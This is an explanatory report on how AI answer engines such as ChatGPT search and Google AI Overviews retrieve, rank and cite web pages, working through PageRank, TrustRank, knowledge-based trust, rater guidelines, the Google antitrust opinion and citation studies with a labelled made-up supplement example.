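# How AI answer engines weight the authority of sources, and where that weighting is decided

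## How an answer engine finds, reads and cites its sources

An answer engine searches for pages and writes an answer to a question based on them, usually with links to some of them. ChatGPT search and Perplexity are answer engines, and so are two features of Google Search: AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, a conversational version of the same service. Readers using an ordinary search engine open the results and compare them for themselves, but an answer engine does most of the comparing before the reader sees anything. Some part of the system therefore has to give some pages more weight than others.

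Most answer engines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the engine fetches documents for each question and gives them to a language model, so that the model need not answer from memory alone. The name and basic design come from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a text-writing model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia and showed that replacing the copy with a newer one could update the system's knowledge.

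### One question and four pages

Consider a made-up supplement, marrowleaf extract, about which scientists have published almost nothing. Someone asks an answer engine, "Is marrowleaf safe to take every day?" Four web pages are relevant to the question.

- A national health agency has a page on sixty herbal products. Its staff last revised the page three years ago and gave marrowleaf two sentences, to the effect that the evidence is too thin to judge.
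- A newspaper ran an article this spring. The reporter interviewed the scientists behind a forty-person trial, who saw no serious harm over eight weeks.
- On a forum, a user who takes a blood thinner describes a week of bleeding gums after starting marrowleaf. Thirty replies down, a pharmacist explains why the two might interact. Suppose the pharmacist is right.
- A seller has published "The 7 Best Marrowleaf Supplements of 2026", with a paragraph headed "Is marrowleaf safe to take every day?" and a cheerful yes underneath.

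Which page should rank first depends on what the system measures. Relevance is how well a page matches the query, regardless of its publisher's standing. The seller's list ranks first on relevance because its author used the question almost word for word as a heading. Source authority is the standing a system gives a source before checking the particular claim, and the health agency easily ranks first on this measure. Source reliability is how often a source's claims on a given subject are true, and measuring it requires checking past claims. Suppose checkers reviewed fifty old claims about supplements from each publisher and found that the newspaper was right 45 times and the agency 41 times, because the agency leaves outdated pages up. The newspaper would then rank above the agency on reliability, although most systems would give the agency more authority.

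The forum would probably do badly in such a check, yet its thread contains the one warning that a person on blood thinners needs. A source's track record indicates only how likely its next claim is to be true.

### From the web to a ranked list

**Crawling and indexing.** Programs called crawlers fetch pages ahead of time, and the search company stores the text in an index, a database built for fast searching. Publishers can block crawlers with a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that each crawler may fetch. OpenAI runs one crawler for search (OAI-SearchBot) and another for collecting training text (GPTBot), so a publisher can allow one and block the other. Anthropic also uses separate crawlers for these purposes, according to the *Bot reference* published by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. If the newspaper blocks OAI-SearchBot, its article will not appear in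 ChatGPT search answers, however good its record on supplements, though a bare navigational link to the site may still appear.

To appear in Google's generative features, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet (a short extract). Its site must also be included in those features through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes this control as a choice for publishers that doesn't affect how a site ranks elsewhere in Search.

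**Deciding to search.** A model with access to a search tool doesn't have to use it. In the version that Google offers to app developers, the model first determines whether a search would improve its response, and if not, it answers without one. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews appear only when Google's systems determine that they add something to the ordinary results, and often they do not appear. If the model answers from memory, none of the four marrowleaf pages can be cited.

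**Query rewriting.** The engine usually replaces the user's question with its own search queries, a step Google calls "query fan-out". In Google's example, a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds might produce searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations*, studied this step by sending 651 questions about American home internet service to the small models with web search that OpenAI and Google offer to programmers. OpenAI's model turned each question into about four keyword-style queries and kept 43% of the user's words. It added the current year in 23% of its queries and a brand that the user had not mentioned in 28%. For marrowleaf, the queries might be "marrowleaf side effects", "marrowleaf drug interactions" and "marrowleaf supplement safety 2026". The interactions query helps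 the forum thread, and the year helps the seller, who put the year in the page's title. If the model had added the health agency's name, that would have helped the agency's page instead.

What the model learned in training affects its search queries before it has read any pages. ChatGPT's model included a brand in its queries 67% of the time when it would have recommended that brand without searching, against 11% otherwise. The queries also vary between runs. Two runs of the same question on the same day had under 3% of their queries in common, so two people who ask about marrowleaf an hour apart may get answers built from different pages.

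**Retrieval.** The component that fetches candidate pages is the retriever, and many retrievers work with embeddings. An embedding is a numerical representation of meaning: a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network computes from a piece of text. Training adjusts the network until texts that belong together get similar lists. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words and computed an embedding for each. When a question came in, they computed an embedding for it too, and compared it with the stored ones by inner product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The retriever's weight for a passage *z*, given a question *x*, was proportional to

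exp( **d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*) ),

where **d**(*z*) is the passage's embedding and **q**(*x*) the question's. A passage whose inner product is one unit higher gets about 2.7 times the weight.

Matching by meaning helps the forum thread, because the embeddings of "My gums bled for a week" and "marrowleaf side effects" can be close together even though the phrases share no words. It works less well for the health agency, whose two sentences on marrowleaf are in a 100-word passage that also covers the next three plants in alphabetical order, so the passage's embedding represents herbs in general.

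The formula doesn't account for who published a passage. Lewis and colleagues didn't need it to, because every passage came from Wikipedia. They had settled the question of authority by choosing that index, before anyone typed a query. The question arises again when an engine searches the open web.

**Re-ranking.** A re-ranker orders the candidates before the model reads them, and it can use evidence that the retriever ignored. The publisher's standing can affect the order here, for instance through PageRank, Google's score for a page based on the links pointing to it. Google describes its generative features as "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems", so the agency's page could still place well despite a weak match in meaning if the site ranks well on other grounds. Outsiders can see much less of OpenAI's re-ranking. Chen and Koudas found that the order of ChatGPT's results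 followed similarity of meaning more closely than shared keywords, but that neither explained much of the order, and the rest comes from signals they could not observe.

### From the list to an answer

**Placing text in the context.** The context is everything the model is given to write from: the question, the operator's instructions and the retrieved text. Engines often give the model extracts rather than whole pages. In November 2026 Google said that, for AI Overviews, it checks that the ranked results are relevant to the query and gives the model snippets from them (reproduced in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*). A snippet from the top of the forum thread would include the bleeding gums and leave out the pharmacist's explanation thirty replies down. The order of the extracts can also matter. When Chen and Koudas gave models the same eight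 sources in rotating order, ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers if it came first and 43% if it came last, while Google's model showed no such difference.

**Writing.** In the 2020 design one can write down exactly how much each page counts. In one of their two versions, Lewis and colleagues had the model consider an answer *y* in the light of each passage separately, and then added up the results using the retriever's weights:

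*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

A made-up example shows how the weights affect the answer. Suppose the seller's list has a weight of 0.4, the thread 0.3, the newspaper 0.2 and the agency's page 0.1. Suppose also that the model's probability of writing "yes, it is safe" is 0.9 given only the list, 0.3 given only the thread, 0.5 given only the newspaper and 0.2 given only the agency's page. The overall probability of a yes is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.57. If the order of the weights is reversed, so that the agency's page has 0.4 and the seller's list 0.1, the probability drops to 0.38, even though the pages and the writing model are the same.

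Answer engines today mostly don't compute this sum. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, formally describes the model as taking the top-ranked pages into one context and writing from all of them together. At that stage, the pages no longer have explicit weights. If the agency and the seller disagree, the outcome depends on the order of the extracts, any instructions about sources, tendencies the model picked up in training, and the model prior, meaning the assumptions about brands, publishers and facts built into the language model before it reads any retrieved page. The early system built by Lewis and colleagues also drew on its model's memory. On one set of questions, it gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained it.

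**Attaching citations.** Google says the model composes a response from the search results and then links to pages that support it. Schwartz reports that Google's systems choose which links to show by balancing relevance and quality signals from Search against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. They also look for more supporting pages while the model is still writing. So a link can go to a page that agrees with a sentence even if the model drew the sentence from somewhere else. For example, the model might take the finding about the eight-week trial from the newspaper but link to another site that reported the same trial.

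**Filtering.** Post-hoc filtering removes or demotes sources after retrieval, or withholds or changes an answer after the model has written it. In May 2024, after AI Overviews had produced some odd and wrong answers, Google (2024) limited the use of user-generated content (text that members of the public can post or edit) in responses that could give misleading advice. It also tightened the conditions under which overviews appear for health questions. Filtering out user-generated content protects readers from much of the bad advice on forums, which people can plant on purpose, but it would very likely also remove the marrowleaf thread and its true warning.

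### Being retrieved, being cited and being influential

A page can matter to an answer in three ways that are easy to confuse. The engine retrieves a page when its search returns it, and cites a page when it attaches a link. A page is influential if the answer would have been different without it. Martinez calls this influence "absorption" and points out that an engine may cite a source without using it, or paraphrase a source without linking to it. Testing for influence means running the question many times with the page in the context and many times without it, then comparing the facts and wording of the answers. A single pair of answers would prove little, because the wording varies from run to run.

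All 22,315 cited addresses that Chen and Koudas collected from ChatGPT were among the results of the model's own searches, so for ChatGPT, citation does imply retrieval. Most retrieved pages are not cited, however. The searches returned about 26 pages per question and ChatGPT cited three, and the citations don't show what the other 23 contributed. An answer can also include material that has no source page. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the user had not mentioned, no page it cited contained the name.

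In the marrowleaf answer, the sentence "a typical dose is 500 mg a day" might come from the seller's list, while the only link shown goes to the health agency. A reader would reasonably take the dose for official advice. Anyone who counted links would credit the agency, although the seller had supplied the part that the reader will act on.

### Where authority can enter

In the steps above, a source's authority can be weighted in the ranking, the model and the filter. It can also be weighted in written rules, such as a developer's instruction to prefer official sources on health, a business customer's list of permitted websites, a publisher's robots.txt file or a statute.

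| Place | What carries the authority | Who decides | Possible effect on the marrowleaf pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Scores that determine which pages reach the model, and in what order | The company that runs the search index | The agency's page climbs above the seller's list |
| Model | Learned habits about which publishers and brands to believe | The model's developer, largely through the choice of training data and methods | The model sides with the agency when the seller disagrees |
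| Filter | Tests that remove sources or hold back answers | The company that operates the answer engine | The forum thread disappears |
| Written rules | Instructions, lists of allowed or blocked sites, opt-outs, statutes | Developers, business customers, publishers, lawmakers | The newspaper's article never enters the index |

Written rules take effect at different stages. A publisher's refusal applies at crawling, a list of permitted sites at retrieval, and an instruction to prefer official sources only when the model writes. The stage affects how strictly a rule is enforced. If a customer's list leaves out the seller's website, the search tool can exclude it automatically, so the page never reaches the model. By contrast, an instruction to distrust sellers leaves the page in the context, and whether the model follows the instruction depends on its training.

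## How search ranking scores the authority of a page

A ranking system can work out a page's authority before anyone searches, because evidence such as who links to the page does not depend on the query. The best-known score of this kind is PageRank, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed at Stanford in the 1990s and founded Google on. In its guide to its ranking systems, Google still lists PageRank as part of core ranking but says that how it works has changed a lot since then.

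### Counting links

PageRank gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score of a page *p* as

*r*(*p*) = α · Σ *r*(*q*) / ω(*q*) + (1 − α) · 1/*N*.

The sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*. ω(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and α is a constant, usually 0.85. At that value, each page divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to, and every page also gets a small fixed amount.

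The formula also describes someone surfing the web at random. On each page, they follow one of the links with probability 0.85, and otherwise jump to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time this surfer spends on it in the long run.

Suppose the web consists only of the four marrowleaf pages. The health agency links to the newspaper's article. The newspaper links to the agency and to the forum thread, and the thread links to the agency. The seller also links to the agency, to look respectable, but nobody links to the seller. The fixed amount is 0.15/4 = 0.0375. If every page starts with a score of 0.25, the agency's score after one round is

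0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.125 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.569,

where 0.125 is the newspaper's score split between two links. The same round gives the newspaper 0.25, the thread 0.144 and the seller 0.0375. Putting the new scores back into the formula and repeating gives, after about twenty rounds, 0.394 for the agency, 0.373 for the newspaper, 0.196 for the thread and 0.0375 for the seller. The newspaper and the thread have one incoming link each, but the newspaper's comes from the top page, which links to nothing else.

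This calculation does not depend on marrowleaf, or on whether any of the pages is right. It is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the seller drops its link to the agency and sets up six empty pages that exchange links with its list. The seller's score rises to 0.330 and the agency's falls to 0.119, because a surfer who lands on any of the seller's seven pages can now leave only by getting bored and jumping to a random page.

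Six pages would make no difference on the real web, so spammers built them in bulk. Gyöngyi and colleagues at Stanford and Yahoo looked for the effect in the August 2003 index of AltaVista, then a well-known search engine. They sorted 31 million sites by PageRank into twenty groups, each holding 5% of the total score, and checked a sample by hand. Of the sites they could classify, almost a fifth in the second-highest group were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth groups.

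### Starting from trusted pages

TrustRank, the remedy that Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, changes one term of the formula. It gives the fixed amount only to seeds, which are sites that a person has inspected and approved, instead of equally to every page. From the seeds, the score spreads along links. A random surfer who gets bored now always jumps to a seed. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

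On the four-page web, the scores depend on the choice of seed:

| Page | PageRank | PageRank after the seller adds six pages | TrustRank, agency as seed | TrustRank, newspaper as seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency | 0.394 | 0.119 | 0.452 | 0.356 |
| Newspaper | 0.373 | 0.116 | 0.384 | 0.452 |
| Forum thread | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.163 | 0.192 |
| Seller | 0.038 | 0.330 | 0 | 0 |

The seller scores zero under TrustRank, with or without its six extra pages, because no path of links leads to it from a seed. Whichever of the agency and the newspaper is the seed ranks first, even though the links are the same. TrustRank therefore shifts much of the decision about authority to whoever chooses the seeds.

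In the AltaVista experiment, mostly one person chose the seed sites. The team computed which sites led to the most others by following links outwards, took the top 25,000, and dropped those missing from the major web directories, which left about 7,900. Gyöngyi, who had watched professional spam hunters at work, then inspected 1,250 of them and approved 178. To qualify, a site had to be free of spam and have a clearly identifiable authority in control of its contents, such as a government body, a university or a company. The team required this because such sites are less likely to go bad after a few months, but the rule excluded ordinary forums. The team also left 22 hosts of personal pages out of the evaluation, because too many different people wrote the pages for anyone to judge a whole site good or bad.

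TrustRank worked well against spam. Its top five groups of sites contained almost no spam, and spam sites from the second-highest PageRank group fell seven groups on average. This tests whether a site is trying to deceive search engines, but an honest site can still give wrong information about herbs.

TrustRank can also misjudge pages. A good page that nobody links to gets a score of zero unless it is a seed. The method also assumes that good pages rarely link to bad ones, but a spammer can create such a link by posting on an unmoderated forum. In the example, suppose the agency is the seed and the seller posts a link in the thread. The seller's score goes from zero to 0.171, above the thread's own 0.112, because the six extra pages can raise it again once there is some trust to pass on. Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, objected more broadly that the seeds may not cover every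 topic and that the scores favour larger communities of sites. They proposed sorting the seeds by topic and computing a separate trust score for each. A specialist site on herbal medicine would presumably score better under that scheme, if the seeds included one on the subject.

### Scoring facts instead of links

Readers want a source that gets its facts right, and links and respectable owners are only indirect signs of that. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) tried to measure accuracy directly. The team, all at Google, used 16 extraction programs to pull three-part facts, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), from more than two billion web pages. They defined a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. In this report's terms, that measures reliability rather than authority.

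Nobody can check 2.8 billion facts by hand, so the method estimates the facts and the sources together. It assumes that a source with accuracy *A* gives the true value with probability *A*, and each of *n* possible false values with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. Suppose the newspaper, with an accuracy of 0.9, puts marrowleaf in the daisy family, while two sellers' sites, each with an accuracy of 0.4, put it in the mint family. With ten possible false values, the likelihoods are

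- daisy: 0.9 × 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.00324
- mint: 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0016.

After allowing for the nine remaining families, the method gives daisy a probability of 0.63 and mint 0.31, so one good source outweighs two poor ones. It then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts that source states, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing much.

The calculation treats the sources as independent. If a third seller copies the mint claim from the other two, the calculation gives mint a probability of 0.75, even though the copy adds no evidence about the plant. Dong and colleagues knew of ways to detect copying, but of none that was ready for billions of web sources.

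Much of "Knowledge-Based Trust" deals with errors made by the programs that extract facts from web pages, which are far more common than errors on the pages themselves. In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as USA and two as Kenya, but five extraction programs together produce twelve readings of USA and twelve of Kenya. A method that accepted every reading would attribute the programs' errors to the pages. The paper's method estimates the quality of the programs separately, so it can give less weight to readings from programs that repeatedly disagree with the rest.

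The researchers scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites for accuracy. On 2,000 randomly chosen sites, the scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. The researchers checked 100 sites with very high accuracy scores by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of fifteen popular gossip sites, fourteen were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all fifteen were in the bottom half for accuracy. Forums often had low accuracy scores too. One of the answers that lowered the score of Yahoo Answers said the Welsh actor Catherine Zeta-Jones was born in New Zealand.

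This is good evidence that being linked to is different from being right, at least for facts that fit into three parts, but many facts don't fit. Three quarters of the addresses yielded fewer than five facts each, and some sites scored highly for trivia, such as a site about Hindi films that repeatedly stated that the films were in Hindi. A warning that marrowleaf may interact with blood thinners would be hard to extract from a forum thread, and harder to check against other pages if few of them mention it.

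The method also still depends on someone's choice of authority. The results improved when the team set each source's starting accuracy by comparing the source with Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of giving every source 0.8. The team also evaluated the results against labels drawn largely from Freebase. In effect, Freebase's role was rather like that of Gyöngyi's 178 sites.

### Raters and the models that learn from them

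Large search engines now combine many signals, some of which come from models trained partly on examples that people supply. At Google, people called search quality raters score pages and results using a long manual, the *General Guidelines* (2025). The manual has a separate section on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which can affect a reader's health, finances or safety. Whether to take a supplement every day is one such topic.

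The most important criteria here are experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, or E-E-A-T. Google added experience, meaning first-hand or real-world knowledge of the subject, in December 2022 (Google, 2022). Google considers trust the most important of the four, as the search news site Search Engine Roundtable noted at the time. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* uses a medical institution's health site, with content from doctors, as its example of a site that scores well. The health agency fits that description. The forum user has experience of marrowleaf and the pharmacist has expertise, but a rater can't easily tell that a username belongs to a pharmacist.

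One of the raters' jobs is to compare two sets of results side by side, one from the current version of Search and one from a proposed change. They don't set the position of any particular page, but if the manual leads them to prefer results with more institutional pages, changes that favour such pages will tend to pass. The manual can therefore influence ranking through the changes Google adopts, and also through the models Google trains on raters' scores. No ranking program awards points for each criterion in the manual, and in that sense John Mueller of Google was right to say in May 2026 that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", as Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported.

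Training of this kind often works with pairs. Suppose a ranking model gives the agency's page a score of 1.2 for a query and the seller's list 1.9. A common formula turns the difference into the probability that the agency's page is the better result:

1 / (1 + exp(1.9 − 1.2)) ≈ 0.33.

If the raters preferred the agency's page, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise this probability. After many such pairs, the model also gives higher scores to pages that resemble the ones raters liked, including pages no rater has seen. The system may then contain no list of trusted sites and no single number that represents the weight on authority.

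### What the Google antitrust case revealed

Search companies say little about how they combine all this. Judge Amit Mehta gave an unusually detailed account of Google's system when he decided which data Google must share with competitors after it lost an antitrust case. His remedies opinion of 2 September 2025, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), draws on internal documents and sworn testimony.

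Google computes many signals for each page and combines them into broader ones. Mehta compares this structure to a pyramid, with a few signals at the top that feed into the page's final score. One of these measures quality and another measures popularity. PageRank, a "key quality signal", is lower down and feeds into the quality score. Most of the quality score comes from the page itself, which the plaintiffs' lawyers seemed to accept when they questioned Google's expert, the computer scientist James Allan. Two exhibits suggested that the popularity signal uses visits recorded by Google's Chrome browser and the number of links between pages, but the plaintiffs offered no testimony about the signal and Mehta declined to go further.

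One exhibit that Mehta quotes describes PageRank as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source". This sounds more like TrustRank than the original PageRank formula, in which every page receives the same fixed amount and there are no known good sources. If the description is accurate, a person or program at Google determines which sources are known to be good, and the passage does not identify them.

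Quality and popularity affect the order of results and also help Google determine how often to crawl a page. If the health agency revises its two sentences on marrowleaf, a high quality score would help the new version reach the index sooner.

Learned models also contribute top-level signals. The most important for answer engines is RankEmbed, with its later version RankEmbedBERT. This deep-learning model matches queries and pages by meaning, even if a page lacks some of the words in the query. The District Court found that Google trains it mainly on scores from human raters and an undisclosed percentage of 70 days of search logs, which record what people searched for and clicked on. It needs only a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models and gives better results. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, testified that it was particularly helpful for rare queries, which would include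 almost anything about marrowleaf.

Ratings and clicks can both carry judgements about authority into the model. Raters have read the manual on expertise and trust, and people searching may well click on names they recognise. Mehta describes the ratings as scores Google uses to measure the quality of its results. That description leaves open how much the ratings reflect a publisher's standing and how much they reflect the page's fit with the query.

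### FastSearch and the question of links

When a Gemini model needs web pages to base an answer on, Google uses a system called FastSearch. Relying on testimony from Elizabeth Reid, then head of Google Search, Mehta wrote that FastSearch is "based on RankEmbed signals" and produces an abbreviated list of ranked results. It is faster than ordinary Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality than the fully ranked ones.

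The wording of the District Court's opinion doesn't support a conclusion as strong as the one some commentators have drawn, that links play no role in AI Overviews. They reason that FastSearch supplies the pages, FastSearch runs on RankEmbed, and RankEmbed learns from clicks and ratings instead of links.

The passage is about grounding Gemini models in general, and the products it names are the Gemini app and Vertex AI, a service for business customers. AI Overviews use a branch of the Gemini family, so the passage may cover them too, but Mehta does not say so there. He describes "RankEmbed signals" as a set of search ranking signals but does not list them, and a system based on those signals could also use others.

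Links could also matter before FastSearch runs. A page has to be in the index before any system can retrieve it, and Google scores the pages it crawls and tries to leave out those with no value to users. The quality signal, which uses PageRank as an input, then helps determine how fresh the indexed copy is. RankEmbed's training data may also reflect links, because the search logs record clicks on results that Google had already ranked, partly by PageRank, and pages that ranked higher because of links had more chances of being clicked.

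Google's own advice also suggests that links still matter. In May 2026, eight months after the opinion, Google (2026) announced a guide for site owners in which it describes retrieval for its generative features as relying on the core Search ranking systems. PageRank is one of those systems. The description is broad, and Google has no need to tell site owners exactly which system does what, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that links no longer count at all. A more cautious reading is that links may count for less in an abbreviated ranking than in a full one. Finding out how much less would require measuring what live engines cite.

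A commentator in Tech Policy Press read the same passage differently but also went too far, taking it to suggest that grounding a model requires only a smaller set of targeted, high-quality websites. A system can retrieve fewer documents for each query without searching a smaller collection. When Mehta mentions quality, he means the quality of the results, which he says is lower.

### Adding authority to relevance

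The formula that Lewis and colleagues used to weight passages has no term for authority, and neither does any other ranking based only on the similarity of embeddings. If the seller copied the agency's passage word for word, the copy would get the same embedding and therefore the same weight. Training on clicks and ratings can shift what counts as similar, so that passages in the style of an official source score higher. But a seller can imitate that style, and the text alone doesn't prove who published it.

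An engine that wants authority to count must get it from somewhere else, such as the links, a list of trusted sites or the publisher's record. The simplest way to include it is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) · relevance + λ · authority.

Relevance and authority are both on a scale from 0 to 1 here, and λ is the weight on authority. Suppose the seller's list has a relevance of 0.92 and an authority of 0.10, and the agency's page has 0.70 and 0.95. If λ is 0.1, the seller's list ranks first, by 0.838 to 0.725. If λ is 0.3, the agency's page ranks first, by 0.775 to 0.674. The order flips at a λ of about 0.21. The pages and the evidence are the same in both cases, so in this simple system whoever sets λ decides which page ranks first.

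With made-up values for the other two pages as well, the whole list looks like this:

| Page | Relevance | Authority | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.920 | 0.674 |
| Forum thread | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.850 | 0.655 |
| Newspaper | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.765 |
| Health agency | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.700 | 0.775 |

The order matters most if a system like FastSearch passes only a few documents to the model. If it passes two and authority has no weight, the model writes from the seller's list and the forum thread. With a weight of 0.3, it writes from the agency's page and the newspaper, which is safer in most respects but leaves out the pharmacist's warning about blood thinners. Adding a third page wouldn't restore the warning, because the seller's list ranks third.

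## What live answer engines retrieve and cite

Outsiders have to infer how much weight an answer engine gives to authority by sending it thousands of questions and counting the pages it cites. Chen and Koudas did this every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026 and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most of the answers were to their 651 questions about American home internet service, a market with a few big brands. The rest were to 55 questions about proposal-writing software for architects, engineers and builders, a market of small, little-known vendors.

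In this study, "ChatGPT" means GPT-5.4 nano and "Gemini" means Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Both are small models that the researchers queried through APIs, so the consumer apps may behave differently. Perplexity's model, for instance, cited nothing in 96% of its answers through the API. The questions were all commercial, in English and about the American market. Google treats health as a special case in its manual for raters, so authority may well count for more in a question about marrowleaf than in one about broadband.

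Even the two main engines differed greatly in how many pages they cited and whose. ChatGPT cited two pages per answer on average, and 64% of its citations in the internet market were to the providers' own websites. Gemini cited ten pages per answer, and 83% of its citations were to third parties.

### Comparing pages on the same website

Consultants who sell advice on getting cited often tell publishers to add a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ) to their pages. A simple count of citations can make this advice look good even if it is useless. Suppose the health agency and the marrowleaf seller each have 100 pages, with these made-up figures:

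| Website | Pages with an FAQ block | Citations for each | Pages without one | Citations for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency | 80 | 9 | 20 | 10 |
| Seller | 20 | 2 | 80 | 3 |
| Both together | 100 | 7.6 | 100 | 4.4 |

On each website, a page with an FAQ block gets one fewer citation than a page without one. Across both sites combined, pages with FAQ blocks get 73% more citations, because most of them are on the agency's site, which the engines cite more for other reasons. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

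Chen and Koudas found the same pattern. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter. An FAQ block was associated with 18.1% more citations across websites, but with 3.4% fewer between pages of the same website, a difference too small to distinguish from none. Summary boxes, author names and structured data (labels in a page's code that describe its contents to machines) also appeared to help across websites but had no clear effect within them.

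For the comparison within websites, the researchers fitted the equation

log₂(1 + *c*) = α_w + **β** · **x** + ε,

where *c* is the number of times the engines cited a page over the 90 days, **x** is a list of the page's features, and ε is whatever the features leave unexplained. The term α_w is a separate level for each website. It absorbs everything that a site's pages have in common, such as the owner's reputation, so the effects in **β** come only from differences between pages of one site. An effect of 0.208, for example, means about 15.5% more citations, because 2 to the power 0.208 is about 1.155.

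Of the fourteen features they tested, only two passed all five robustness checks on the full set of pages, and both measure how well a page matches the questions. Pages had 15.5% more citations when their best paragraph matched a question one standard deviation better (roughly, a typical difference between pages), and 14.1% more when their title did. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of two million citations, also found that matching the question was the strongest predictor, at about 30% more citations per standard deviation. Both findings support the seller's decision to copy the question into a heading.

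This method deliberately removes the effect of a publisher's standing, so it can't measure that effect. Chen and Koudas therefore also compared whole websites, using five measures of a site's authority or popularity, including a version of PageRank. Scoring one standard deviation higher on any of these measures was associated with 21% to 30% more citations. But the association turned slightly negative once they adjusted for how many of a site's pages the engines had cited. The advantage of authoritative sites therefore seems to come from having more pages cited, rather than more citations per page. Authority could still matter, since a site's reputation could be one of the reasons its pages are cited at all.

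### How much the engine's own search explains

All the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site. Chance doesn't account for the rest, because the pages that the engines cited often on odd-numbered days were mostly the same on even-numbered days (correlation 0.82).

To see what happens before the answer, the researchers sent the questions again through the API, which for ChatGPT returns the model's searches and the ranked list of pages they found. They did this 13 times, finishing on 7 October. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned, and it cited higher-ranked pages more often: 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. How often a page appeared in these lists, and how often in the top five, explained 32% of the variation within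 websites (95% confidence interval 24% to 42%). When the researchers shuffled these figures among the pages of each site as a check, the share fell to 0.05%.

In the software market, retrieval explained 30% and page features 10%, but that comparison rests on 629 pages and the difference could be chance.

For ChatGPT, much of the decision about which pages count happens during the search, before the model writes anything. The 32% figure is evidence of where that decision happens, but it explains very little about why some pages are chosen over others. The signals that determine the search ranking are undisclosed, and authority could account for a large part of them or almost none.

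The model also affects which pages are cited. Among pages with the same rank, the odds of a citation were 1.7 times as high for a brand's own page as for other pages, about half as high for lists, and under a third as high for Reddit threads. If this holds for supplements, "The 7 Best Marrowleaf Supplements of 2026" would be less likely to be cited once retrieved, and so would the forum thread with the warning about blood thinners.

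### Links and Google's rankings

The antitrust opinion left open whether links still matter when a Gemini model looks for web pages. Chen and Koudas found that, among pages of the same site, one standard deviation more linking websites was associated with 33.7% more citations from Gemini and 3.7% more from ChatGPT. This is evidence against links having dropped out of Google's system, but not proof, because the researchers measured the links after the citations and a useful page may attract both. For ChatGPT, they could also check which of the retrieved pages it cited, and links made no measurable difference to that choice.

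Gemini's sources nevertheless differed greatly from Google's ordinary results. The researchers ran the models' own queries through Google and Bing within two days, with the location set to the US. Only 5.6% of the pages Gemini cited were in Google's top ten, and 93% weren't in the top fifty. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 0.7% were in Google's top ten and 0.5% in Bing's, and 97% weren't in Google's top fifty. But about half of ChatGPT's pages came from websites that had some page in Google's top fifty, so ChatGPT often used the same publishers as Google but different pages.

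AI Overviews appear to stay closer to ordinary search. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 and compared the sources using Jaccard similarity, the number of pages two lists share divided by the total number of distinct pages across them. Two lists of nine pages that share three score 0.2. The average was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary Google results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google makes both. In an audit that Martinez summarises, Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were outside the top ten ordinary results and 27% were outside the top hundred.

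In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted shared domains instead of shared pages for 1,000 requests such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". The overlap with Google's top ten ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) also found that overlap was lowest among OpenAI's models.

Grossman and colleagues also compared Google with Bing on a sample of 100 queries, using a measure that gives more weight to top-ranked results. The ordinary results from Google and Bing agreed less with each other than Google's did with AI Overviews or Gemini. A low overlap with Google therefore doesn't show that a language model is judging sources in a new way. Search companies have always ranked pages differently, and a publisher who does well with one can't assume the same of the others.

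### Brands and websites the model remembers

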